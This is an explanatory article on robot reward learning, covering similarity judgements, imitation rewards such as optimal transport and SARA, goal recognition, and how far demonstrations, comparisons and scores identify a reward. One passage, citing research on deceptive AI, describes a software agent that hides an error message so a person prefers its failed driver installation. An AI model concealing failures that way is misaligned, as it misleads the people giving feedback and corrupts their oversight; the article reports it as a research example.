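*Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) gets more information from each triplet by also asking which two behaviours are most different. Together, the two answers rank all three pairs by similarity, so there are six possible responses instead of three. The paper aims to produce varied behaviour rather than to infer what someone wants, but the same question would work for SIRL.

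Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, object that similarity questions are a chore people must finish before they can customise their robot. They asked 25 people to design signals for a small household robot by browsing thousands of videos, sounds and head movements. The software grouped the options each person explored or ignored into triplets, with two explored and one ignored or the reverse, and used them to train an embedding with the same two-term loss as SIRL. Trying an option took nine seconds on average, compared with 27 seconds to choose a favourite from three.

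This saving requires a stronger assumption, that any two behaviours a person ignored are alike. The person may have skipped one for being too loud and the other for being too dull. If bad behaviours differ from one another more than good ones do, the assumption will often be wrong. The method also discards information about which behaviours people prefer. People presumably explore what appeals to them, but the loss would be the same if the labels "explored" and "ignored" were swapped.

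Forty-two new people then ranked behaviours, and the researchers tested how well different embeddings predicted their choices. Combining the browsing data with reconstruction training gave the best predictions for videos and sounds. For head movements, a random network tied for first place, so the surprising result from the SIRL simulations also occurred with real people.

Other researchers have gone back to naming the features. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) show a person two situations and ask in which one the robot better respects a particular feature, such as distance from the laptop. The robot respects that feature better when the mug beside the laptop is empty than when it is full. If the feature is distance from a stove and the stove is off in both situations, the person can answer that they are equal. This question separates how much a feature matters in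 the circumstances from how much the person wants it overall, which a SIRL triplet can mix up. With simulated people, the method needed a tenth as many preference comparisons as competing methods to reach the same accuracy, but somebody has to name the features first.

People can name the relevant features in plain language. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a person watches the robot and types a correction, such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model then adds a missing feature, widens an existing one (from laptops to all electronics, say) or removes an irrelevant one. The robot learns the features' weights from demonstrations. The system, FLEX, uses the correction only to identify which features matter, although this one also shows that coffee near the laptop is bad. The paper acknowledges that this wastes information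 in corrections such as "Stay even further away from the laptop". Similarity answers don't contain this information about which behaviour the person prefers.

In a study, 12 participants rated FLEX higher on three of five measures, including how well it understood their intent, than a system that could only add features. The researchers had again chosen the preferences in advance. FLEX also relies on a language model's common sense, which, according to the paper, is likely to fail for personal or unusual preferences. A question about likeness might still help in those cases, because the person doesn't have to put the feature into words. No one has compared FLEX, the browsing method or the questions about named features with similarity questions, so it isn't known which would teach a robot most in an hour of someone's time.

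### Likeness judgements on a larger scale

The arm in SIRL received positions and rotations as input, whereas a household robot would more often start from camera images. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) works with images, but it learns what matters from people's preferences instead of their judgements of similarity.

For still pictures, though, similarity judgements are plentiful. According to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025), the THINGS database contains 4.7 million judgements of 1,854 object images from 12,340 people. Muttenthaler and colleagues used this database to train a "teacher" model to imitate human judgements. It agreed with people on 61.7% of triplets, close to the limit of about 66.7% that disagreement between people sets for any model. They then used the teacher to generate as many artificial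 judgements as they needed about a much larger set of images, and retrained other vision models on them.

The retrained models also improved on tasks that did not involve judging likeness. When they classified images after seeing one example of each class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 cases. This supports the idea behind SIRL that learning what people find alike makes later learning easier. However, the gain was in recognising objects, and an embedding that puts lizards near other animals may still ignore how close a mug passes to a laptop. A teacher for robot movements would first need human answers about movements, and any feature missing from those answers would probably also be missing from the millions of artificial ones.

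## Can closeness to approved behaviour take the place of a reward?

SIRL's embedding captures which behaviours people find alike, but a robot that uses it still needs comparisons to learn which ones are good. Some other methods skip the comparisons or use them differently. They assume that recorded behaviour is good if an expert produced it or people preferred it, and they score new behaviour by how close it is to those recordings.

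### Matching averages

Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning, from 2004, is an early example. The robot looks for behaviour whose average features are within a small tolerance, ε, of the expert's:

|robot's average total − expert's average total| ≤ ε, for every feature

If the reward is a weighted sum of these features, the robot's average reward differs from the expert's by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With weights of 2 on clearance and −1 on length, and ε = 0.1, the gap is at most 0.3. This bound holds even if the robot never learns the weights.

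But very different behaviours can have the same averages. Suppose a person always passes 2 metres from the laptop on a 5-metre walk. A robot matches both averages if it alternates between a 4-metre walk that passes 0.5 metres from the laptop and a 6-metre walk that passes 3.5 metres from it. Someone who mainly wants to avoid near misses would object, but the features don't include near misses.

*Discriminatively Learning Inverse Optimal Control Models for Predicting Human Intentions* (Gaurav and Ziebart, 2019) points out that this ambiguity makes feature matching less useful for predicting what people will do. The maximum-entropy method removes the ambiguity by choosing a single distribution over trajectories that matches the feature averages.

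### Moving one walk onto another

*Optimal transport* compares the recorded states themselves. Imagine the states of a new walk as equal piles of sand and the states of the approved walk as equal holes. The distance between the walks is the cost of the cheapest plan for moving the sand into the holes:

distance = the minimum, over plans, of the sum over pairs of states of (share moved × cost of moving it)

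Each state of the new walk gets a reward of minus its contribution to the distance, so the rewards add up to minus the distance.

Suppose the approved walk has three recorded positions: the door at (0, 0), a point to the left of the table at (2, 2), and the desk at (4, 0). The laptop is at (2, 0), and all numbers are in metres. Each position holds a third of the sand. The table below compares four new walks between the door and the desk. The third column gives the cost based on position. The last column gives the cost based on how far the mug has come across the room and how far it is from the laptop.

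| New walk | Middle position | Distance by position | Distance by progress and clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, close to the laptop | (2, 1) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Right, close to the laptop | (2, −1) | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Right, well clear of the laptop | (2, −2) | 1.33 | 0 |
| Approved walk in reverse | (2, 2) | 0 | 0 |

If we measure distance by position, the wide walk on the right scores worst, even though it keeps the mug as far from the laptop as the approved walk does. So choosing a distance measure amounts to deciding what the person cared about.

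The last row shows a different problem, which is that transport ignores the order of the states. Carrying the mug from the desk back to the door therefore gets a perfect score. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as treating a trajectory as a bag of states. These rewards can be higher for doing the steps of a task in the wrong order, and *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (2025) reports that simulated robots learned undesirable behaviour from them.

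One remedy allows matches only between states at about the same point in the two recordings. This works if the robot moves at roughly the demonstrator's pace, but the same paper found that a badly chosen time window can still let the robot get the order wrong. Plain transport is less sensitive to pace. *See to Touch* (2023) notes that a robot that repeats its first state, and so runs one step late, loses very little reward.

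Pooling several demonstrations can also make a bad trajectory score as well as an approved one. If an engineer pools the approved left walk with a wide right walk that is equally approved, an exact copy of either walk has a distance of 0.67 from the pool, and so does carrying the mug straight over the laptop. *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling* (2023) avoids this by scoring each new trajectory against only its nearest demonstration.

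### How much of the machinery is necessary?

In *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used optimal transport to add rewards to large sets of recorded behaviour, then trained a policy on that data with a standard learning algorithm. They report that, with a single demonstration, the policy consistently performed as well as one trained on the true rewards.

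*Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (Dong, Omori and Ross, 2025) compares transport with a much simpler reward, the negative of the distance to the nearest state in the demonstration. It tests both with and without a timing rule on 32 benchmarks. On one set of recordings of a simulated one-legged hopping robot, training with the true reward scored 94.7, transport 65.6 and the simple distance 87.0. The transport score varied a lot between training runs, but it was far from consistently matching the true reward's score.

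The simple distance was often enough when robots learned from fixed recordings, but methods without a timing rule made little or no progress when robots learned by trial and error. In that setting, a robot judged by the simple distance can score well by standing at the door forever, because it is always at an approved state. Transport prevents this by requiring a match for every approved state, but it still ignores their order.

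### One encoding for everything people preferred

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* starts from human comparisons instead of expert demonstrations. Its method, SARA, splits up the compared pairs, putting winning trajectories in a preferred set, losing ones in a non-preferred set, and tied ones in both.

One neural network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers that reflects the order of its states and actions. The program then randomly splits the preferred trajectories into two halves and does the same with the non-preferred ones. A second network condenses each half into 16 numbers. Training makes these numbers more similar between the two preferred halves and between the two non-preferred halves, and less similar between preferred and non-preferred halves. The program draws new halves in every round, so the networks have to learn what the preferred trajectories have in common.

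The measure of closeness is *cosine similarity* (cos), which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If P₁ and P₂ are the encodings of the preferred halves, and N₁ and N₂ those of the non-preferred halves, the loss for P₁ is

loss = −ln(exp(cos(P₁, P₂) ÷ 0.1) ÷ [exp(cos(P₁, P₂) ÷ 0.1) + exp(cos(P₁, N₁) ÷ 0.1) + exp(cos(P₁, N₂) ÷ 0.1)])

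If all three similarities are 0.8, the loss is 1.10. If the similarity to the two non-preferred halves falls to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.09.

After training, the networks condense the whole preferred set into one encoding, which stays fixed. The reward at each moment is the cosine similarity between this encoding and the encoding of the new trajectory up to that point. Two trajectories that reach the same state by different routes can therefore get different rewards in that state.

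### Wrong labels

SARA's main advantage is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a mislabelled comparison shifts the rewards of both trajectories in the wrong direction, and the shift is largest when the model had given the right answer a high probability. In SARA, a mislabelled trajectory is only one of a large set, so it has less effect.

If people compare 100 pairs and get 20 wrong, the preferred set contains 80 trajectories that were better and 20 that were worse, while the other set has the reverse. With 40 mistakes, the mixtures are 60 to 40 and 40 to 60, which are much harder to tell apart, and with 50 they are identical. SARA may do better than these proportions suggest because its networks can give little weight to trajectories that don't resemble the rest of their set. In the hopping data, trajectories that people had labelled as preferred but had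 a low true reward ended up far from the preferred encoding.

This protection depends on people making different mistakes. If a camera angle makes the arm look further from the laptop than it is, many people will make the same mistake, and the preferred trajectories will have that mistake in common.

Breaking up the pairs also loses information. If a trajectory worth 7 beats one worth 5, and one worth 4 beats one worth 1, the preferred set contains the 7 and the 4, while the 5 counts as non-preferred even though it is worth more than the 4.

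In the main tests, the researchers took human comparisons for six datasets of recorded behaviour, randomly flipped a share of the labels, and trained policies on the resulting rewards. The table gives average scores for three of the datasets. Preference Transformer learns a reward with the Bradley-Terry model, and DPPO trains a policy from preferences without learning a reward function.

| Dataset | Flipped labels | Preference Transformer | DPPO | SARA |
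|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mixed-quality recordings | 0% | 74.5 | 69.0 | 84.7 |
| | 20% | 49.8 | 68.7 | 82.9 |
| | 40% | 58.7 | 32.5 | 65.8 |
| Hopper, many expert recordings | 0% | 89.6 | 108.1 | 80.5 |
| | 20% | 68.1 | 28.9 | 85.2 |
| | 40% | 53.1 | 55.1 | 83.4 |
| Kitchen tasks, mixed | 0% | 53.3 | 43.6 | 50.5 |
| | 20% | 44.7 | 46.1 | 49.0 |
| | 40% | 49.5 | 49.3 | 42.7 |

SARA beat Preference Transformer on three of the six datasets when 0% or 10% of the labels were flipped, and on five of the six when 20% or 40% were. Its average lead over all 24 combinations of dataset and error rate was 5.5 points. The reported p-value for this lead is 0.0065, but that overstates the evidence because the test treats the four error rates on each dataset as independent. The scores are also noisy. DPPO did better on the expert hopper recordings with 40% of the labels flipped than with 20%, which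 is hard to explain except by chance.

A further test supports the explanation in terms of sets. It used a version of SARA that contrasted individual trajectories and then fitted a Bradley-Terry reward. With 20% of the labels flipped, this version scored 64.2 on the mixed-quality hopper recordings, compared with SARA's 82.9. The two scored about equally on the expert recordings. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* acknowledges that Bradley-Terry models can do better when labels are reliable and the recordings contain a lot of expert behaviour.

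SARA's rewards usually correlated better with the true rewards than Preference Transformer's did, but a higher correlation didn't always lead to a better policy. On the expert hopper recordings with no flipped labels, the correlation was 0.55 for SARA and −0.09 for Preference Transformer, yet Preference Transformer produced the better policy.

### Recognising a goal before the person gets there

Closeness can also help a machine work out which of several known goals someone is pursuing. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes a person who may be walking to a grocery shop in the north-east or to work in the south-east. Two routes to the shop are equally short, but this person always takes the one that starts north, through a park. If they set off east, they are probably going to work. A model that assumes only that people take short routes can't distinguish the two goals from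 that first move.

GRAIL trains one policy per candidate goal to imitate earlier trips to that goal. It then compares the observed part of a new trip with what each policy would have done:

score for a goal = −(the average, over the observed steps, of (policy's action − observed action)²)

The machine picks the goal with the highest score. If the person heads east, written (1, 0), and the shop policy predicts north, (0, 1), the shop scores −2. The work policy predicts east and scores 0. The score doesn't include how often the person goes to each place, so it isn't a probability.

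Elhadad and colleagues recreated the park example in a small simulated grid. They measured success by F1, which is 1 when a method finds every case of each goal with no false alarms. After the first 20–40% of each trip, GRAIL scored 1.0. The baseline, which learns from rewards how to reach each goal, scored 0.3–0.5. The test favoured GRAIL because the simulated walker had the same fixed habit in the training and test trips.

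In a second test, the walker made pointless turns before every action. With six candidate goals and 30% of the trip visible, the simplest version of GRAIL scored 0.84 and the baseline scored 0.57. When the walker took the shortest path, that version did worse than the baseline in all nine conditions, although more elaborate versions did better than it in some. Each goal had only seven training trips and three test trips, and the true goal was always among the candidates.

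GRAIL learns the habit but not the reason for it. If the park closes, its shop policy will still predict that the person will go north. A reward model could adjust if someone had included a feature for parks.

Gaurav and Ziebart kept the reward model but changed how they trained it. The maximum-entropy method normally picks the weights that make the observed trajectories most probable. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal, but weights estimated from little data can make those probabilities inaccurate. Gaurav and Ziebart instead picked the weights that made the correct goal most probable, given the first part of each trajectory.

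One test used recordings of people steering a robot's arm towards one of several hanging balls. After 60% of the movement, accuracy was 92.8% with the new training and 64.3% with the old. After 20%, both methods scored 28.6%, and after 80%, even guessing the nearest ball was always right. In recordings of everyday activities such as making cereal, the new training raised accuracy at the 60% point from 84.1% to 90.1%. However, the share of each goal's cases that the method identified, averaged over goals, fell from 94.2% to 87.5%, so some goals became harder to recognise. Weights chosen to tell goals apart may also be a less accurate description of what people care about on the way to a goal.

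### When movement and purpose come apart

People with different goals can move the same way, at least for a while. Someone who picks up a mug may be about to drink from it or wash it. A score based on closeness can't tell the two goals apart until the movements diverge, and neither can a reward model without other evidence.

A change in the surroundings is a more serious problem. Suppose someone moves the laptop onto the approved route. A robot that copies positions will now carry coffee over the laptop, while one that has learned to value keeping clear of it will take another route.

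Different movements can also serve the same goal. In one of SARA's tests, a simulated arm could reach a target by turning clockwise or anticlockwise, and in all the approved examples it turned anticlockwise. When the researchers added SARA's reward to an ordinary reward for reaching the target, the arm turned anticlockwise even to a new target that was closer the other way. The longer turn is wasteful unless the person cares about the direction, perhaps because something is in the way, and the examples alone can't show whether they do.

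Defenders of these methods can reply that the problem is the distance measure, and that a machine can learn a better one. *Imitation Learning with Sinkhorn Distances* (Papagiannis and Li, 2020) calculates transport costs from learned features instead of raw states. *Align Your Intents* (2024) uses a learned space in which distance reflects how long it takes to get from one state to another, so two points on either side of a wall are correctly treated as far apart. But a mug can move from beside a laptop to above it in a moment, so this measure treats the two positions as close even though the person may care a great deal about the difference. People's similarity judgements, as used in SIRL, could provide a more suitable distance.

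Even an ideal distance measures only how far a trajectory is from the approved one, not whether the difference is an improvement. If the approved walk passes 2 metres from the laptop, it penalises passing at 3 metres as much as passing at 1 metre, though a careful person would prefer 3 metres, other things being equal.

### Doing better than the demonstrator

For the same reason, an exact copy of the approved behaviour gets the highest possible score. If the approved walk is 5 metres long, a 4.5-metre walk with the same clearance is better but scores lower. With enough demonstrations, imitation alone can average out a demonstrator's random wobbles, but it gives no reason to correct a fault that all the demonstrations share.

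The usual answer is to choose better behaviour to imitate. Luo and colleagues used the best recorded episodes as demonstrations, and the algorithm learned from the other recordings how to get close to them. Dong and colleagues did the same with a single episode. On the mixed-quality hopper recordings, copying all the recorded behaviour scored 29.8, while learning from a reward based on distance to the best episode scored 87.0. The robot far outperformed the average behaviour in the data, but this doesn't show that it outperformed the episode it was copying.

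Both studies used the true reward to find the best episodes. Luo and colleagues say they did this only for ease of evaluation, and that in practice an expert could provide demonstrations separately. Either way, somebody has to judge which behaviour is good. SARA relies on people's comparisons for this, so its preferred set can include movements that nobody could demonstrate by hand. For the robot to keep improving, people would have to compare its new behaviour and update the set, and *Similarity as Reward Alignment* leaves such continuous feedback to future work. Other methods train on small deformations of a demonstration and assume the original is better.

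### Whose behaviour is worth copying?

Copying a skilled demonstrator is a poor strategy for someone who wants something different. Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas (2023), in *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity*, tested whether people take this into account. They had 150 adults in the UK play an online game in which gems of different colours were worth different points. Participants first watched two simulated players, one of whom valued the gems as the participants did.

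To decide whom a participant had copied, the researchers compared paths using

similarity = exp(−average distance between the two players at each moment)

When participants knew the gems' values but couldn't see where the gems were, 63 out of 72 followed the player who shared their values, in both rounds. When the gems were new and of unknown value, 50 out of 72 did so in the first round and 55 in the second. Following that player is like copying a friend's order from a foreign menu because you both usually like the same food.

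Another 78 participants chose between two new players, knowing only which of the original players each one agreed with. In the first round, 52 followed the player who probably shared their values, but in the second only 41 did, which is close to chance. Taylor-Davies and colleagues suggest that some participants were curious about the gem they hadn't tried.

The participants seem to have inferred what the players wanted before deciding whom to imitate. If so, closeness to someone's behaviour was useful to them only after they had judged that person's goals. But 53 participants mentioned choosing at random, and some may have thought that one player was better at the game, despite being told that the players were equally capable.

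## What could demonstrations, comparisons and reward signals reveal with unlimited data?

Scoring behaviour by its similarity to approved recordings does not reveal why people approved of them. Inferring a reward function is meant to identify the reason, but several reward functions can fit the same behaviour perfectly. When they do, no amount of data of the same kind will show which one is correct.

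A reward function is *identifiable* from a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would rule out every other candidate. If other candidates would remain, it is only *partially identifiable*. For example, similarity judgements only partially identify a reward, because even unlimited answers can't show whether a person wants the mug near the laptop or far from it. Sometimes the data determine the best policy but not the reward, which is enough for a machine that only has to act.

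Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what demonstrations, comparisons and scores leave undetermined about a person's reward function. They group all the reward functions that would produce the same data. The ambiguity within a group is harmless if every function in it leads to the same decision. These results are upper limits on what a machine can learn, because they assume unlimited data from a person whose choices exactly fit the machine's model of them.

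### Two reward functions for one walk

Suppose a person can walk from the door to the desk either directly or by way of the window. The door, window and desk are the three states, the walk ends at the desk, and the discount factor, γ, is 0.9. The reward is 0 for the step from the door to the window, 3 for the step from the window to the desk, and 1 for the direct step. The return is therefore 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for the window route and 1 for the direct route.

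*Potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, produces a different reward function with the same best route. It gives every state a number, its potential Φ, and changes the reward of each step:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

A state that ends the walk must have a potential of 0. In the table, the potential is 1 at the door and 2 at the window.

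| | Original reward | After shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Door to window | 0 | 0.8 |
| Window to desk | 3 | 1 |
| Door to desk | 1 | 0 |
| Return by the window | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Return by the direct route | 1 | 0 |

In the first column, the person seems to get nothing from reaching the window and a lot from the next step. In the second, the person seems to enjoy reaching the window. But the window route is better by 1.7 in both columns.

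This holds for any potentials. Arriving at the window adds 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the return, and leaving it one step later subtracts 2, which discounting reduces to 1.8, so the two cancel. Only the starting state's potential remains, so every complete walk from the door loses exactly 1. A robot can't gain extra reward by going back and forth to collect the 0.8 repeatedly, because shaping also subtracts 1.1 from the reward for the step from the window back to the door.

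### What each kind of data leaves open

When actions have uncertain outcomes, the reward can change in another way without affecting behaviour. Suppose that carrying a full mug past the laptop ends in a spill half the time. A reward of −4 for a spill and 0 for no spill averages −2, the same as a reward of −2 whether or not the coffee spills. Someone who goes by the average would behave identically in either case. Skalse and colleagues allow any redistribution of reward between outcomes that keeps the average for each action the same.

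The table summarises their results for a single environment. The rows with Boltzmann choices assume that the machine knows the rationality coefficient, β. In every row, the rewards of steps that nobody could take also remain undetermined.

| Unlimited data | Changes to the reward that the data can't reveal |
|---|---|
| Every best action in every state | Any change that keeps exactly the same actions best |
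| Boltzmann choices of actions in every state | Potential shaping, and redistribution between an action's outcomes |
| Boltzmann comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state |
| Noiseless comparisons of complete trajectories | The same shaping, multiplying all rewards by a positive number, and sometimes more |
| Exact scores of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with a potential of 0 at every starting state |
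| Boltzmann comparisons of fragments of any length | None |
| Exact scores of single steps | None |

Perfect demonstrations leave the most uncertainty about the reward. If the person always takes the window route, the machine learns only that this route has a higher return than the direct one. Returns of 2.7 and 1 fit this, but so do 100 and 1. Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Skalse and colleagues exclude that case by assuming that the person sometimes takes every best action, so an action that never occurs must be worse.

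Recordings of perfect behaviour reveal even less than the first row of the table indicates, because they cover only the states the person visits. The reward in other states could be almost anything, as long as the penalty for getting there cancels any benefit. If a person never goes round the right of the table, a machine can't rule out that they love a particular spot on that side but hate the step that leads to it.

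Imperfect demonstrations are more informative. If β = 1 and the window route is better by 1.7, the person takes it 85% of the time. If it were better by 99, they would practically never go straight to the desk. So how often they choose the worse route reveals how much worse it is. It still can't reveal potential shaping, which leaves the difference between the routes unchanged.

### Why mistakes help

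The same reasoning applies to comparisons. If a person prefers walk A to walk B with probability P, the Boltzmann model gives

R(A) − R(B) = ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) ÷ β

Suppose the person prefers A to B 88% of the time and B to a third walk, C, 73% of the time. With β = 1, A's return is about 2 higher than B's, and B's is about 1 higher than C's. The returns of A, B and C must then be about 3, 1 and 0, plus a shared constant. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) use this argument in *When Your AIs Deceive You* to show that unlimited Boltzmann comparisons determine the best policy, since adding the same constant to every return changes no decision.

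If β is unknown, the scale of these returns can't be determined. But the best policy is the same at any scale, because multiplying every return by the same positive number doesn't change which policy has the highest average return.

A person who never makes mistakes would always prefer trajectory A to B and B to C. The robot would learn only the order from these comparisons, which isn't enough when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose it can either produce B for certain or take a gamble that leads to A or C with equal probability. If the returns of A, B and C are 3, 1 and 0, the gamble averages 1.5 and is better than B. If they are 3, 2 and 0, the order is the same but B is better. The comparisons don't determine which choice the person would want.

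A researcher could solve this by asking the person to compare gambles. If A, B and C have returns of 3, 1 and 0, the person would be indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A one time in three and C otherwise. Skalse and colleagues show that perfect answers to all such questions determine the returns up to an added constant and a positive scale factor, as in the standard theory of expected utility.

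So noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones, but only if the machine's model of the noise is exactly right. If one answer in ten is random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the frequencies of 88% and 73% imply differences of about 2.5 and 1.1 instead of 2 and 1. Skalse and colleagues warn that many kinds of noise, unlike Boltzmann noise, don't reveal how large the differences are.

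The assumption of unlimited data also matters a great deal. With a difference of 2 and β = 10, the person would choose the worse walk about once in 485 million comparisons, so in any real dataset they would look like someone who never makes mistakes.

Similar options don't add to the ambiguity if the machine uses the right choice model. LESS corrects the probability of choosing a trajectory for how many similar trajectories there are. This correction doesn't depend on the reward, so the machine can undo it and recover the same differences in return from choice frequencies as it would under the Boltzmann model.

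The result for comparisons also requires the person to see everything that matters. Lang and colleagues describe a software agent that hides an error message while installing drivers. A person may prefer the attempt with the clean log to one that displays the error, although both installations failed. Even a machine with exact information about what the person saw and believed may be unable to work out the returns, because different returns can produce the same expectations in the person.

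### Short clips and exact scores

Comparisons of complete walks don't reveal how much each step contributes, but comparisons of fragments can if people are willing to compare a single step with an empty clip in which nothing happens. The empty clip has a return of 0, so how often people prefer the step reveals its reward.

Actual studies use more restricted questions. If all clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward of every step changes both returns equally, so the comparisons can't reveal the constant. In the three-state example, subtracting 2 from the reward of every step would leave comparisons of single steps unchanged. But the return would become −1 for the direct route, which has one step, and −1.1 for the window route, which has two. The machine could therefore learn the differences between steps perfectly and still choose the wrong route.

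Even when people can compare fragments of any length without noise, how much their comparisons reveal about the reward depends on the environment. In some environments, the ranking of the fragments determines the reward up to its scale, for example because a tie shows that one step is worth exactly as much as two others in succession. In other environments, the ranking reveals little more than which steps have higher rewards and which have a reward of 0.

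Exact scores avoid most of these problems. If people could report the exact return of every complete walk, their scores would also determine the constant that Boltzmann comparisons leave open. They still wouldn't show how each return is divided between the steps. For example, with potentials of 0 at the door and 2 at the window, the rewards along the window route become 1.8 and 1, but the return remains 2.7. Exact scores for each step would determine those rewards too.

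A person who gives a walk seven out of ten probably doesn't have its exact return in mind. With unlimited data, the machine can average out random errors if they are as likely to be high as low, but more data won't correct for uneven use of the scale. Suppose walks A, B and C have returns of 3, 1 and 0, and the person consistently scores them 9, 8 and 4. A machine that takes the scores literally will rank B above an even chance of A or C, although the gamble has a higher expected return. Unless the machine knows how the person uses the scale, it can rely only on the order of the scores.

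A designer's reward formula produces exact numbers, so unlimited output from it would reveal the formula completely. But the designer may have written down something other than what they wanted.

### Comparisons against demonstrations

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compare the two sources in a setting without noise. Researchers in *machine teaching* study which examples a teacher who already knows the reward should give a learner. Larian and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so each correct answer becomes a constraint on the weights:

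w · (features of the better trajectory − features of the worse one) ≥ 0

A complete set of comparisons provably leaves a smaller range of possible weights than a complete set of demonstrations. The example of three walks from the door shows why.

| Walk | Clearance from the laptop | Length | Reward for w = (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 m | 5 m | −1 |
| Right | 1 m | 4 m | −2 |
| Winding | 1.5 m | 6 m | −3 |

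A demonstration of the left walk shows that it is at least as good as each of the other two. These two constraints don't determine whether the right walk is better than the winding one. Weights of (2, 0.5), which would mean that the person likes long walks, also make the left walk best. A comparison in which the person prefers the right walk to the winding one rules out those weights, because they would make the winding walk better.

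The proof follows the same steps. Every constraint from a demonstration is also a constraint from some comparison, so comparisons can't leave more weights possible than demonstrations do. They leave fewer if at least one comparison adds a constraint that the demonstrations don't imply. Larian and colleagues assume that such a comparison exists. This is reasonable in most environments, but it means that the claim of strictly fewer weights follows almost directly from an assumption.

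They prove similar results for two other kinds of feedback. When a person corrects a robot's trajectory, the robot compares two trajectories with the same starting state. When a person presses an emergency stop, the robot compares stopping with continuing along the same path, so it learns nothing from the stop about features that don't occur on that path. A complete set of comparisons includes both kinds of constraint and others.

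Some of the advantage of comparisons comes from pairs with different starting states. A demonstration shows only the best way to proceed from where the person is, whereas a comparison can be between a walk from the door and a walk from the kitchen. The theory requires people to choose the walk with the higher return, but they may not do so. A clumsy walk from an easy starting point may have a higher return than a skilful walk from a difficult one, and someone might still choose the skilful one.

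The proof also treats a demonstration as a set of comparisons between single trajectories. That fits environments where each action has only one possible outcome, as in the paper's experiments. When outcomes are uncertain, a demonstrator who chooses a 50-50 chance of trajectory A or C over a guaranteed B shows that the average return of A and C is at least as high as B's. Even a complete set of noiseless comparisons between A, B and C can't show this.

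### One example of each

Comparisons reveal more with unlimited data, even though a single demonstration usually rules out far more rewards than a single comparison. In the three-walk example, only the direction of w matters, since multiplying both weights by a positive number never changes which walk is better. Comparing the left and right walks leaves half of all directions possible, while a demonstration of the left walk leaves 20% and all three comparisons together leave 9%.

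A comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit of information. A demonstration is a choice from many options, so it can carry more. If a machine initially assigns equal probability to 1,000 routes, observing which one the person takes can provide up to about ten bits. But a person who never makes mistakes will only demonstrate the best routes, and once the data include one from each starting state, repeats add nothing. Comparisons can still reveal how the person ranks all the routes they would never take.

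Larian and colleagues measured this in one small grid with two features, using between 1 and 20 randomly chosen examples of each kind. Demonstrations left the smallest range of weights at every number of examples, and comparisons came close only from about 15. On average, comparisons didn't overtake demonstrations within that range, although the paper describes them as doing so as the number of examples grows. That reversal comes from the calculation with unlimited data. Counting examples also leaves out the time each one takes, and recording a demonstration can take a person much longer than answering a question.

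### When the leftover ambiguity matters

Much of the ambiguity is harmless if the machine will act in the same environment. Skalse and colleagues find that Boltzmann comparisons, exact scores and demonstrations all contain enough information to find an optimal policy for that environment, as long as their assumptions hold. Noiseless comparisons are the exception, because they don't determine which gambles a person prefers.

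Potential shaping is usually harmless in a new environment too, provided the discount factor stays the same. In the three-state example, suppose the discount factor drops to 0.2, which makes the robot more impatient. With the original rewards, the window route has a return of 0.6 and the direct route has a return of 1, so the robot should go straight to the desk. With the shaped rewards, the returns are 1 and 0, so it would go by the window instead.

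Redistributing reward between outcomes is more dangerous. In the example of the mug that spills half the time, one reward function gives −4 for a spill and 0 otherwise, while the other gives −2 for passing the laptop whether or not the mug spills. Both average −2 for passing the laptop, so both favour a detour with a reward of −1. If the owner then puts a lid on the mug and it spills only one time in ten, the first function averages −0.4 for passing the laptop, and the robot should take the short way. Under the second, it should still take the detour. Demonstrations with the open mug can't show which function is right.

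Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the new environment changes the probabilities of an action's outcomes, then for any average reward we choose, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that average in the new environment. The theorem assumes that the reward can depend on an action's outcome. The ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the current state and the action, but that restriction would be wrong for someone who dislikes spilling but doesn't mind walking.

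Even when outcomes are certain, an environment's features can limit what feedback reveals. If every route through a room passes at the same distance from a stove, no demonstration or comparison in that room can reveal how much the person cares about the stove. Feedback from a room with the stove in a different place might. Larian and colleagues prove that whenever a second environment allows differences in features that the first doesn't, some wrong weights fit all possible feedback from the first but fail in the second. They also calculated the possible weights for 200 small grid layouts and found that some layouts left only a narrow range, while others left a much larger one.

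### Choosing for the worst case

If several reward functions fit the data, the machine still has to do something. Most existing methods return one of them and act as if it were correct. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the option whose worst possible loss is smallest:

choice = the option that minimises (the maximum loss over every reward function consistent with the data)

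In the lid example, suppose only the two reward functions above remain. The loss is how much worse the robot does than if it had taken the better route.

| | Only spills matter | Passing the laptop always costs 2 | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the laptop | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Take the detour | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

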